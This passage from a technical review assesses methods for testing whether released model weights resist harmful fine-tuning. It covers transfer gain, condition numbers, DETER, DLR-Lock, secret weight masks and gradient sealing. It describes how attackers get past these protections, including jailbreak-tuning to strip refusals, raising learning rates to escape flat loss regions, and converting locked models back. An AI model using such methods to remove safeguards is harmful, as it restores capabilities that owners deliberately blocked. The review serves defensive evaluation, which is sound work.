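which is about 475 times the fine-tuning data. For the same example, Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of roughly 1,000 from the measured curves, so the formula is a rough guide here. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, D_T rises by only half, to about 215 million characters, and the multiple falls to about 72. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4. If piggyback tasks behave similarly, larger releases save a fine-tuner more data, and results from a ResNet-18 will understate what a protection on a large model has to remove.

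The same calculation would give an owner an easily understood measure of how well a protection works. If the protection cut D_T from 142 million characters to 14 million, the released weights would save a fine-tuner only about a tenth as much data as before. But the formula comes from one kind of network and one new task, and Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only where the model had at most a tenth of the data it could use. Beyond that, the curves lie almost on top of each other, so a tiny change in loss produces a huge change in D_T. Hernandez and colleagues also used training settings chosen for training from scratch on text, although they found no improvement in a few checks of the learning rate. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), models the loss directly as a function of pre-training steps and fine-tuning data.

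### Compute saved

Henderson and Mitchell defined one measure of each kind for a protected model. The first covers an attacker who has little data. It is the transfer gain with the search for settings written into the definition:

E_data(n) = max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n)).

Here f is a fine-tuning procedure, D_n is a set of n examples, M is performance on the harmful task, θ is the released weights and θ_r is random weights. Both models get the same search budget. Averaging over several values of n gives a single score, which should be zero or below for a well-protected model. This measure is a vertical reading because it fixes the data and compares performance, although Henderson and Mitchell call it a data cost.

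The second measure covers an attacker with plenty of data, for whom the main benefit of pre-trained weights is speed:

E_compute(p) = C(θ_r, p) − C(θ, p).

C is the compute needed to reach performance p, where compute could mean arithmetic operations, training steps, hours or the number of settings tried. C is a true horizontal reading of the curve, but Henderson and Mitchell left measuring it for future work and measured only the first quantity.

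Henderson and Mitchell experimented with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but not their gender. With the original texts, a network starting from random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples, so they replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pre-training could give an advantage. Their protection repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights before release to make it fail. To test this protection, they gave an attacker 50 trials to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. They repeated the whole search six times with different data and seeds.

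Fine-tuning the protected model worked almost exactly as well as training from random weights at every sample size, while an older method that only removes gender information from the features had no visible effect. This is stronger evidence than a single accuracy, because the attacker searched settings properly and chose them using the full evaluation set, which a real attacker would not have. If two learning curves coincide at every sample size, the released weights also don't reduce the data needed to reach any given accuracy. They could still save compute by letting a fine-tuner reach the same accuracy in fewer steps, which the experiment did not test. The model was also tiny, and the attacker took at most 1,000 steps.

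For a compute test, the tester would record validation accuracy throughout each run and note when it first passes the threshold. The ratio of the two amounts of compute needed to get there is often easier to interpret than the difference, because saving 1,000 steps matters much more to someone who needs 2,000 than to someone who needs a million. For language models, tokens and GPU-hours are more practical units than steps.

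### Condition numbers

Fine-tuning at many sizes takes a lot of compute, so some researchers try to predict its difficulty from the released weights. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) do this for linear probing with the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This ratio sets the usual bound on gradient descent's remaining error. Cutting that bound to a hundredth of its starting value takes 44 steps when κ is 10 and about 4,600 when κ is 1,000.

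Their score, the relative immunization ratio or RIR, compares the effect on the forbidden and permitted tasks:

RIR = (κ_forbidden after / κ_forbidden before) / (κ_permitted after / κ_permitted before).

"Before" means the untreated network for deep networks, and the raw input with no feature extractor for linear models. A score far above 1 is meant to show that linear probing has become harder on the forbidden task relative to the permitted one. The table gives some of the results, averaged over several seeds, so the columns do not always divide exactly.

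| Task and model | Treatment | Forbidden κ multiplied by | Permitted κ multiplied by | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, linear | Zheng and colleagues' method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 |
| House prices, linear | Direct optimisation of κ | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-18 | Zheng and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Stanford Cars, vision transformer | Zheng and colleagues' method | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 |
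| Country211, vision transformer | Raising forbidden κ only | 69.3 | 63.5 | 1.1 |

The last row shows why the RIR needs a denominator. That treatment raised κ by about as much on the permitted task, ImageNet, as on the forbidden one, so its RIR is close to 1. But a high RIR can also come almost entirely from making the permitted task easier. In the second row, the forbidden task's κ rose by only half, yet the RIR was 93. Testers should report both ratios and pay most attention to the one for the forbidden task.

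Zheng and colleagues also ran linear probing on Stanford Cars, where their models learned more slowly than those from the other treatments. Their treatment lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.2% to 62.4%.

The score has several weaknesses as a replacement for a piggyback test. It describes a fine-tuner who freezes the features, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear feature extractors. Even that fine-tuner can get around a high κ, because linear probing with a squared loss has an exact solution that does not require gradient descent. Rescaling the features so that they all vary equally would also help. Under a squared loss, the curvature depends on the images but not on their labels, so two tasks that use the same photographs would get the same score even if the features were excellent for one and useless for the other.

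*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* argues that the condition number κ doesn't fully measure even training speed, because the loss can fall quickly despite a large κ if the gradients are large. The paper derives lower bounds on the remaining error that depend on both κ and the size of the gradients during training. A protection should therefore also place the released weights on a plateau, where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

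BECON adds a term to the training loss for each of these aims. The paper tested the terms separately and together on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. Without either term, the harmful score was 23.9. The condition-number term alone lowered it to 20.1, the plateau term alone to 10.4, and the two together to 3.7. Flattening the loss mattered more here. The comparison is a weaker test of κ itself, because calculating κ for a language model takes too much computation. The condition-number term instead widens the gap between the largest and smallest gradients across parts of each batch, which may be a poor substitute for κ.

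Flat regions are also vulnerable, because an attacker can compensate for small gradients by taking larger steps. BECON's harmful score after five epochs was 1.0 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 54.8 at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The tester could not have predicted from κ or the gradient at release where between those two rates the protection fails.

### Transferability scores

Another group of shortcuts estimates how well a model's frozen features suit a new task. LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence) calculates how probable the task's labels are if they depend linearly on the features. SFDA (self-challenging Fisher discriminant analysis) measures how well the features separate the classes. Both need labelled images but no fine-tuning, so a tester can score many models and datasets quickly.

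These scores could help a tester choose piggyback datasets to which the unprotected model is likely to transfer well, or find the strongest public model for comparison. They are less reliable for judging a protection, because they measure the features at release, and full fine-tuning changes those features. A low score may mean only that the protection scrambled the features in a way that a few epochs of training would undo.

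Ding and colleagues used both scores on several networks, including some pre-trained without labels, with CIFAR-10 as the permitted data and STL-10 as the forbidden data. They found that pruning lowered the scores for STL-10. But their protection trains the network to mix up the forbidden classes by shrinking the distance between class averages relative to the spread within each class. SFDA measures much the same property, so a lower score mainly confirms that this part of the training worked. Their curves from fine-tuning the networks on samples of several sizes are better evidence.

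A high score after protection is more informative than a low one. It means that even a linear classifier can use the features well, so the tester can reject the protection without running the full search. After a low score, someone still has to fine-tune the model to find out whether the protection works.

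## Testing released language models

Language models need a different version of the piggyback test. Unlike image classifiers, they don't start from zero on a new task, and a tester can't train a rival from random weights in minutes.

### What changes from image classifiers

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and users can give it almost any task as text, so it may already do the piggyback task before any fine-tuning. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with the fine-tuning. The tester also has to record the score before fine-tuning, although the difference between the two scores can mislead, as it does with classifiers.

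A language model may also refuse a task it can do. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new, so a tester who wants to measure how well a model learns should choose a task it doesn't refuse. Hossain and colleagues found that the most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with prompts designed to get past refusals.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* distinguishes prevention from removal. Prevention means stopping a fine-tuner from giving the model a capability it never had, while removal means erasing a capability it already has and stopping a fine-tuner from restoring it. Koh and colleagues' test on new tasks is closer to prevention, and their test on the source data is closer to removal.

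The from-scratch baseline is rarely affordable for language models, but researchers who pre-train their own small models can replace it with two reference models that differ only in their training data. The unfiltered model learns from the whole collection of text and shows how well the fine-tuner would have done with no protection. The filtered model learns from the same collection without the documents about the forbidden subject. Much like a classifier trained only on the permitted task, it shows how well the fine-tuner can do with general ability alone. An outside tester who has only the finished weights can build neither model, and has to compare the release with an unprotected version or another public model.

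### Harmless stand-ins

Most of these experiments do not use the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing text from the training data keeps a model from learning a subject. They could not train models large enough to show measurable ability at anything dangerous, so they used medicine, some of which small models can learn from educational web pages. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the model's owner would want to keep, so the experiment can show whether a protection removes medicine without damaging biology.

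Invented facts are a cleaner stand-in for forbidden knowledge when testing prevention. The gradient-sealing paper uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. The researchers trained each model on 180 of these authors and kept the other 20 as the forbidden subject. Because those 20 are invented, pre-training cannot have taught the model about them, so any correct answers after the attack must come from the attack or from guessing.

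The two stand-ins test different kinds of learning. Learning medicine means absorbing a large body of connected knowledge, while learning about 20 invented people is closer to memorising. A protection could slow one without affecting the other, and neither result shows how well it would slow training on weapons or hacking. Glarou and Jaggi, who also used medicine, say that their results do not establish the same trends for hazardous abilities or larger models.

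### Loss in place of accuracy

Small language models often score near chance on multiple-choice questions, whether or not they have a protection. Rathi and Radford tried such questions on their smaller models and found the unfiltered ones too weak to show whether filtering had done anything. They used the loss on held-out text instead:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

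Loss can show progress that accuracy misses. If a model's probability for a correct one-token answer rises from 0.1% to 5% but a wrong answer remains more likely, its accuracy on that question stays at zero while its loss falls by log 50, or about 3.9. Glarou and Jaggi apply this idea to exam questions by measuring a model's loss on the text of the correct answer, without showing it any answer choices. They call this task loss. In their smallest model, DETER raised the medical task loss by 3.94 compared with the unfiltered model, which means the probability of each token in a correct answer fell by a factor of about 50 on average.

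But a tester can't treat loss as a direct measure of usefulness. Rathi and Radford note that measuring loss unfairly favours a protection that acts directly on the loss for forbidden tokens, so they also tested their largest models on exam questions and written answers. Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on unsafe answers and measured the loss on other unsafe answers. They point out that this does not show whether the model's own answers became more harmful. Once models are large enough to score clearly above chance, the tester should also report accuracy or graded answers.

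Rathi and Radford also converted loss into compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's medical loss. For the largest model, hiding individual medical tokens gave the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less. These factors describe the models at release, and fine-tuning the knowledge back in can take far less compute.

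### DETER

Glarou and Jaggi measured directly how much fine-tuning that takes. They trained models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. A classifier scored each document for medical content, and they removed the highest-scoring 20% of the text, measured in tokens. They deliberately set this cut wide. In a test sample, it removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical.

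DETER then uses some of the removed text against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical documents, which account for 5% of the original tokens. In its simplest form, the step is

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_med(θ),

where θ is the weights, η is the current learning rate, L_med is the loss on the medical documents and c sets the strength. The plus sign makes the loss go up. They set c to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. These steps add only about 2% to the compute for pre-training.

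The simulated attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles. After every step of 40,960 tokens, Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on other PubMed articles. They recorded how many tokens the attacker needed to reach the threshold, which was the unfiltered model's loss. This count is a horizontal reading of the learning curve.

The tests used learning rates chosen to favour the attacker, with a separate search for each model and each of three fine-tuning seeds. The next lower and higher rates reached the target more slowly or not at all, so the best rate was not at the edge of the search range. The attacker used the optimiser from pre-training because the alternative was slower.

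The table shows how many million tokens the attacker needed. RMU, the unlearning method for finished models, was applied here to the filtered model. The last column is calculated from the size of the pre-training data.

| Parameters | Filtered only | Medical tokens hidden | Filtered, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtered only | DETER's cost as a share of pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
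| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 | 0.017% |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 | 0.010% |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 | 0.015% |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 | 0.010% |

At the largest size, the attacker needed 20.36 times as much data with DETER as with filtering alone. This is a strong relative result, particularly because the attacker had a separate search for each model and the largest DETER model had almost the same general loss as the unfiltered model.

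Fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens takes little compute in absolute terms. That is about 300 biomedical articles, if each runs to about 7,000 tokens. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, it takes around 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single data-centre GPU can do in about a minute. Searching for a good learning rate would multiply this, but someone who wanted the medical knowledge would hardly notice the difference between 0.10 and 2.09 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these token counts are small and that every protected model reached the threshold.

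The ratio is also imprecise because the filtered 1,030M model needed only about two and a half steps, compared with 51 for DETER. At two steps the ratio would be about 25, and at three it would be 17. A tester could get a finer measurement by using smaller batches near the threshold.

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, but the number of tokens needed to attack it did not grow as a share of the pre-training data. In absolute terms, that number rose about fivefold while the models grew about ninefold. The trend is based on four models, each from a single pre-training run.

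The measurements at release would have been a poor guide to how many tokens an attacker would need. In the 521M model, RMU raised the loss on PubMed by 3.28 compared with the unfiltered model, and filtering alone raised it by 0.23. Yet the attacker needed only 1.4 times as many tokens to undo RMU.

In a second comparison, the version that looked much stronger at release was less resistant to fine-tuning. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps one set for ordinary training and another for the steps that suppress medicine. Glarou and Jaggi tried sharing one set in a 224M model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Sharing raised the PubMed loss at release by 25.23, compared with 8.11 for separate sets. But the attacker needed only 2.47 times as many tokens as after filtering, compared with 3.35 times for separate sets. Sharing also harmed the model's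 performance on biology far more. These figures come from one fine-tuning seed.

The choice of threshold also matters. The table shows the 521M models' medical task loss relative to the unfiltered model, before the attack and when each matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss.

| 521M model | Before the attack | On matching the PubMed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Medical tokens hidden | +2.64 | +2.34 |
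| Filtered, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

None of these models answered medical questions as well as the unfiltered one at that point. The filtered model had become slightly worse at them while it improved on PubMed, so it had probably learned the style and vocabulary of research articles before it learned much medicine. The token counts therefore understate how much training an attacker needs to get a model that answers medical questions well, and a tester who cares about this should set the threshold on accuracy at answering them. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 0.08% of the pre-training tokens. DETER did better than filtering on medical questions throughout, but by the end it did no better than hiding individual medical tokens.

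### Counting GPU-hours

A protection can also make each training step require more computing resources without changing the amount of data needed. Sakamoto and colleagues designed DLR-Lock to do this. It replaces the ordinary feed-forward network in each block of a language model with a chain of about 140 thin layers that has roughly as many weights. The owner trains each chain to copy the output of the network it replaces, then trains all the chains together to copy the original model's predictions.

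The method depends on a difference between using a model and training it. A user can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training requires storing or recomputing these outputs to work out how to change the weights, so a long chain of layers takes more memory or time to train.

Sakamoto and colleagues define the adaptation cost as the cheapest route to a chosen level of performance:

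C_T(g → p) = min over A of C(A), subject to perf_T(A(g)) ≥ p.

Here g is the released model, T is the task, p is the performance the attacker wants, and A is any procedure the attacker can actually carry out. C(A) is its cost in GPU-hours. If the attacker has to try several learning rates to find one that works, all of those trials count. A protection has a locking factor K greater than 1 if, for every task and every level of performance,

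C_T(locked model → p) ≥ K · C_T(original model → p).

This definition fixes two weaknesses of piggyback accuracy by making the strength of the attack part of the measurement and by counting hardware time, which a fixed number of epochs does not measure. Like any measured cost to threshold, though, each result is only an upper bound on the least an attacker would need to reach the threshold. The published ratios also compare individual runs at favourable learning rates and do not count the search for those rates.

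The difference between steps and time is clearest on SST-2, a task that involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Sakamoto and colleagues pre-trained their own models, locked them, and fine-tuned both the original and locked versions until they reached 90% accuracy.

| Parameters | Steps, unlocked | Steps, locked | Time, locked ÷ unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 185 | 191 | 29.1 |
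| 1.7B | 29 | 29 | 20.8 |
| 8B | 174 | 164 | 14.7 |

DLR-Lock is meant to make fine-tuning take more time, and it made each step much longer. A tester who only counted steps, or compared accuracy after a fixed number of steps, would find no protection. The locked 8B model needed slightly fewer steps than the original. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the original model already separates positive from negative sentences, so fine-tuning has little to change in the parts that DLR-Lock replaces.

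On other tasks, the lock also increased the amount of data needed. The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model, on Wikipedia articles. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked model to reach the locked model's best loss. It also had to recompute intermediate results, so it needed 6.4 times as much arithmetic. It took 109 times as long to run. For the 1.7B version, the three factors were 10.0, 13.3 and 189. Neither locked model reached the unlocked model's best loss, so for that target the experiment gives only a lower bound on the resources needed to fine-tune the locked model directly.

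The factor of 109 overstates the compute a competent attacker would need, because it comes from ordinary training code, which runs a long chain of tiny operations inefficiently. Standard compilation software reduced the compute for one training step from 24.1 times the unlocked model's to 5.26 times. Multiplying 5.26 by the factor of 4.8 in tokens gives about 25, a fairer estimate for this model. Someone who wrote specialised training code might get closer to 6.4.

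Memory was less of an obstacle. With 8,192 tokens in each batch, the locked model did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU if every intermediate result was stored. With recomputation, a standard option in training software, it needed 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 that the unlocked model used without recomputation. The lock therefore mainly increases the attacker's training time. A report on such a protection should give tokens, steps, GPU-hours and peak memory, and describe the hardware and software.

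The factor also depends on the task. These results are for the models that Sakamoto and colleagues pre-trained themselves, and each figure is the locked model's cost divided by the unlocked model's.

| Task | Tokens or steps, 0.6B | Time, 0.6B | Tokens or steps, 8B | Time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.5 | 62 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 47.7 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Source code | 1.5 | 39.7 | 1.6 | 26.6 |
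| SST-2 | 1.03 | 29.1 | 0.94 | 14.7 |

Because the definition requires K to hold for every task, K can be no larger than the smallest factor in the table. On SST-2 at 8B, the amount of arithmetic would differ by a factor of only about 1.25, even with recomputation (0.94 × 4/3). The rest of the factor of 14.7 depends on how efficiently the attacker's software runs the thin layers, so better software could reduce it.

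The attacker could also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this would take slightly more compute than locking the model, and about 50 times as much as one of their fine-tuning runs. That would not be worthwhile for a single task, but if one person shared the converted model with 50 others, the extra compute would equal about one fine-tuning run each. The compute measured for a single attacker is therefore a poor guide to how much each person would need if thousands adapted a released model.

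Locking may also damage the model. The public 8B version of Qwen3 fell from 73.0% to 58.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this to a limited training budget and to not having Qwen3's original data. Their own models barely changed on MMLU, but those scored about 25% before locking, which is chance level for four answers, so their scores had little room to fall. Their scores on easier tests, where they were clearly above chance, fell by at most 1.7 points, which is better evidence that an owner with the original data could preserve quality.

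They also varied the length of the chains. Longer chains made each step slower, but a single replacement layer increased the amount of data the model needed about as much as a longer chain did. They attribute the increase to the mismatch with the original design. It may instead be that any network relearned on a limited training budget is harder to fine-tune. A control that replaced each original network with a fresh copy of the same design, trained in the same way as the chains, would distinguish between the two explanations.

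### Private-mask pre-training

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build protection against unauthorised fine-tuning into pre-training. After a short warm-up, they select the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and train only those, leaving the rest at their random starting values. The owner publishes all the weights but keeps secret the list of which ones were trained, called the mask. A fine-tuner without the mask changes both groups, and in theory, changing the untrained weights disrupts what the model has learned. The owner can give the mask to approved users, who then update only the trained weights.

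Their formal definition of the gain from fine-tuning is

Gain = L_pre(before fine-tuning) − L_pre(after fine-tuning),

where L_pre is the loss on the pre-training data. This is an odd quantity for a piggyback test, since a free rider needs only the new task to work. A model could learn the new task perfectly, forget some of its earlier training, and count as impossible to fine-tune.

The accompanying proof also has a gap. It is meant to show that one small training step raises the pre-training loss by at least a constant times η², where η is the learning rate. But the expansion also contains a term proportional to η, and Wang, Li and colleagues say its sign is not guaranteed. For small η this term outweighs the η² term, so the loss could fall instead.

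The experiments report GLUE scores before and after fine-tuning, and do not use this definition. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks. The table gives four of the results for a 1.1-billion-parameter model when the fine-tuner updated all the weights. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In MNLI and RTE, it must decide whether one text follows from another.

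| Task | Guessing (%) | Unprotected, before (%) | Protected, before (%) | Unprotected, after (%) | Protected, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| QNLI | 50 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| MNLI | 33 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| RTE | 50 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

After fine-tuning, the protected model did worse than the unprotected one on all of these tasks, with a large gap of 15.6 points on QNLI. It still improved by 25 points on SST-2 and 27 on MNLI. RTE is weak evidence about the protection, because fine-tuning barely helped the unprotected model either.

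Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the protection preserves the model's original ability, but the scores before fine-tuning can't support this because both models were mostly guessing. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same criticism. Comparing the two models' loss on held-out text would have been a much better test.

The models were weak because they had very little pre-training. It covered about 164 million tokens (20,000 updates, each on 32 sequences of 256 tokens), or 0.15 tokens per parameter, while Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 per parameter. A fully trained model might respond differently to the mask, so the experiment is weak evidence about models an owner would release.

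The baselines are better in some respects. The unprotected model has the same design and training budget, and another control has only a random 70% of its weights trained. The random mask protected less well on most tasks, so the effect does not come only from training fewer weights. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not restore the lost performance, though only three learning rates were tried.

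The paper doesn't include a baseline model fine-tuned from random weights, which would have been easy to run. SST-2 has about 67,000 labelled examples, enough for a small network to learn much of the task without pre-training. If the baseline reached 76%, the protected release would give a free rider no advantage, and the result would be stronger than the paper suggests. If it reached 83%, even the unprotected weights would give no advantage.

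### Larger models and unseen facts

The gradient-sealing paper tests public models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Its method pushes selected internal values into a range where changes to the weights have little effect, which shrinks the gradients a fine-tuner would use. The attacker always trained the model on the same 200 facts about the 20 invented authors. In one test the owner had built the protection with those facts, and in the other with 200 different facts about the same people.

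The scores below measure how readily each model reproduced the correct answers after five epochs of fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No protection | Protection built with different facts | Protection built with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
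| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The protection worked much better when the owner had already seen the attacker's facts. When the attacker used different facts, it didn't protect the 9B model, and none of the eight rival methods did appreciably better. The middle column is the relevant one because an owner can't expect to know exactly which documents an attacker will use.

The results for the smaller models are less informative. The unprotected Qwen3.5-2B learned very little in five epochs, so a low score for the protected version is weak evidence that the protection works. The researchers also chose one learning rate for each model by testing the unprotected version, then used it against every protection. The results may therefore overstate how well the protections would resist an attacker who tuned the settings.

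A different problem affects the paper's test of removal, which uses multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the protected model scored 34.1% and the unprotected one 65.4%. But the unprotected model already knew the material and had averaged 65.2% over the earlier checkpoints, so its score can't show whether the attack could teach anything. A model that had never learned the subject would make a better check. If the same fine-tuning failed to raise that model's score, the tester would know the attack was too weak to test the protection.
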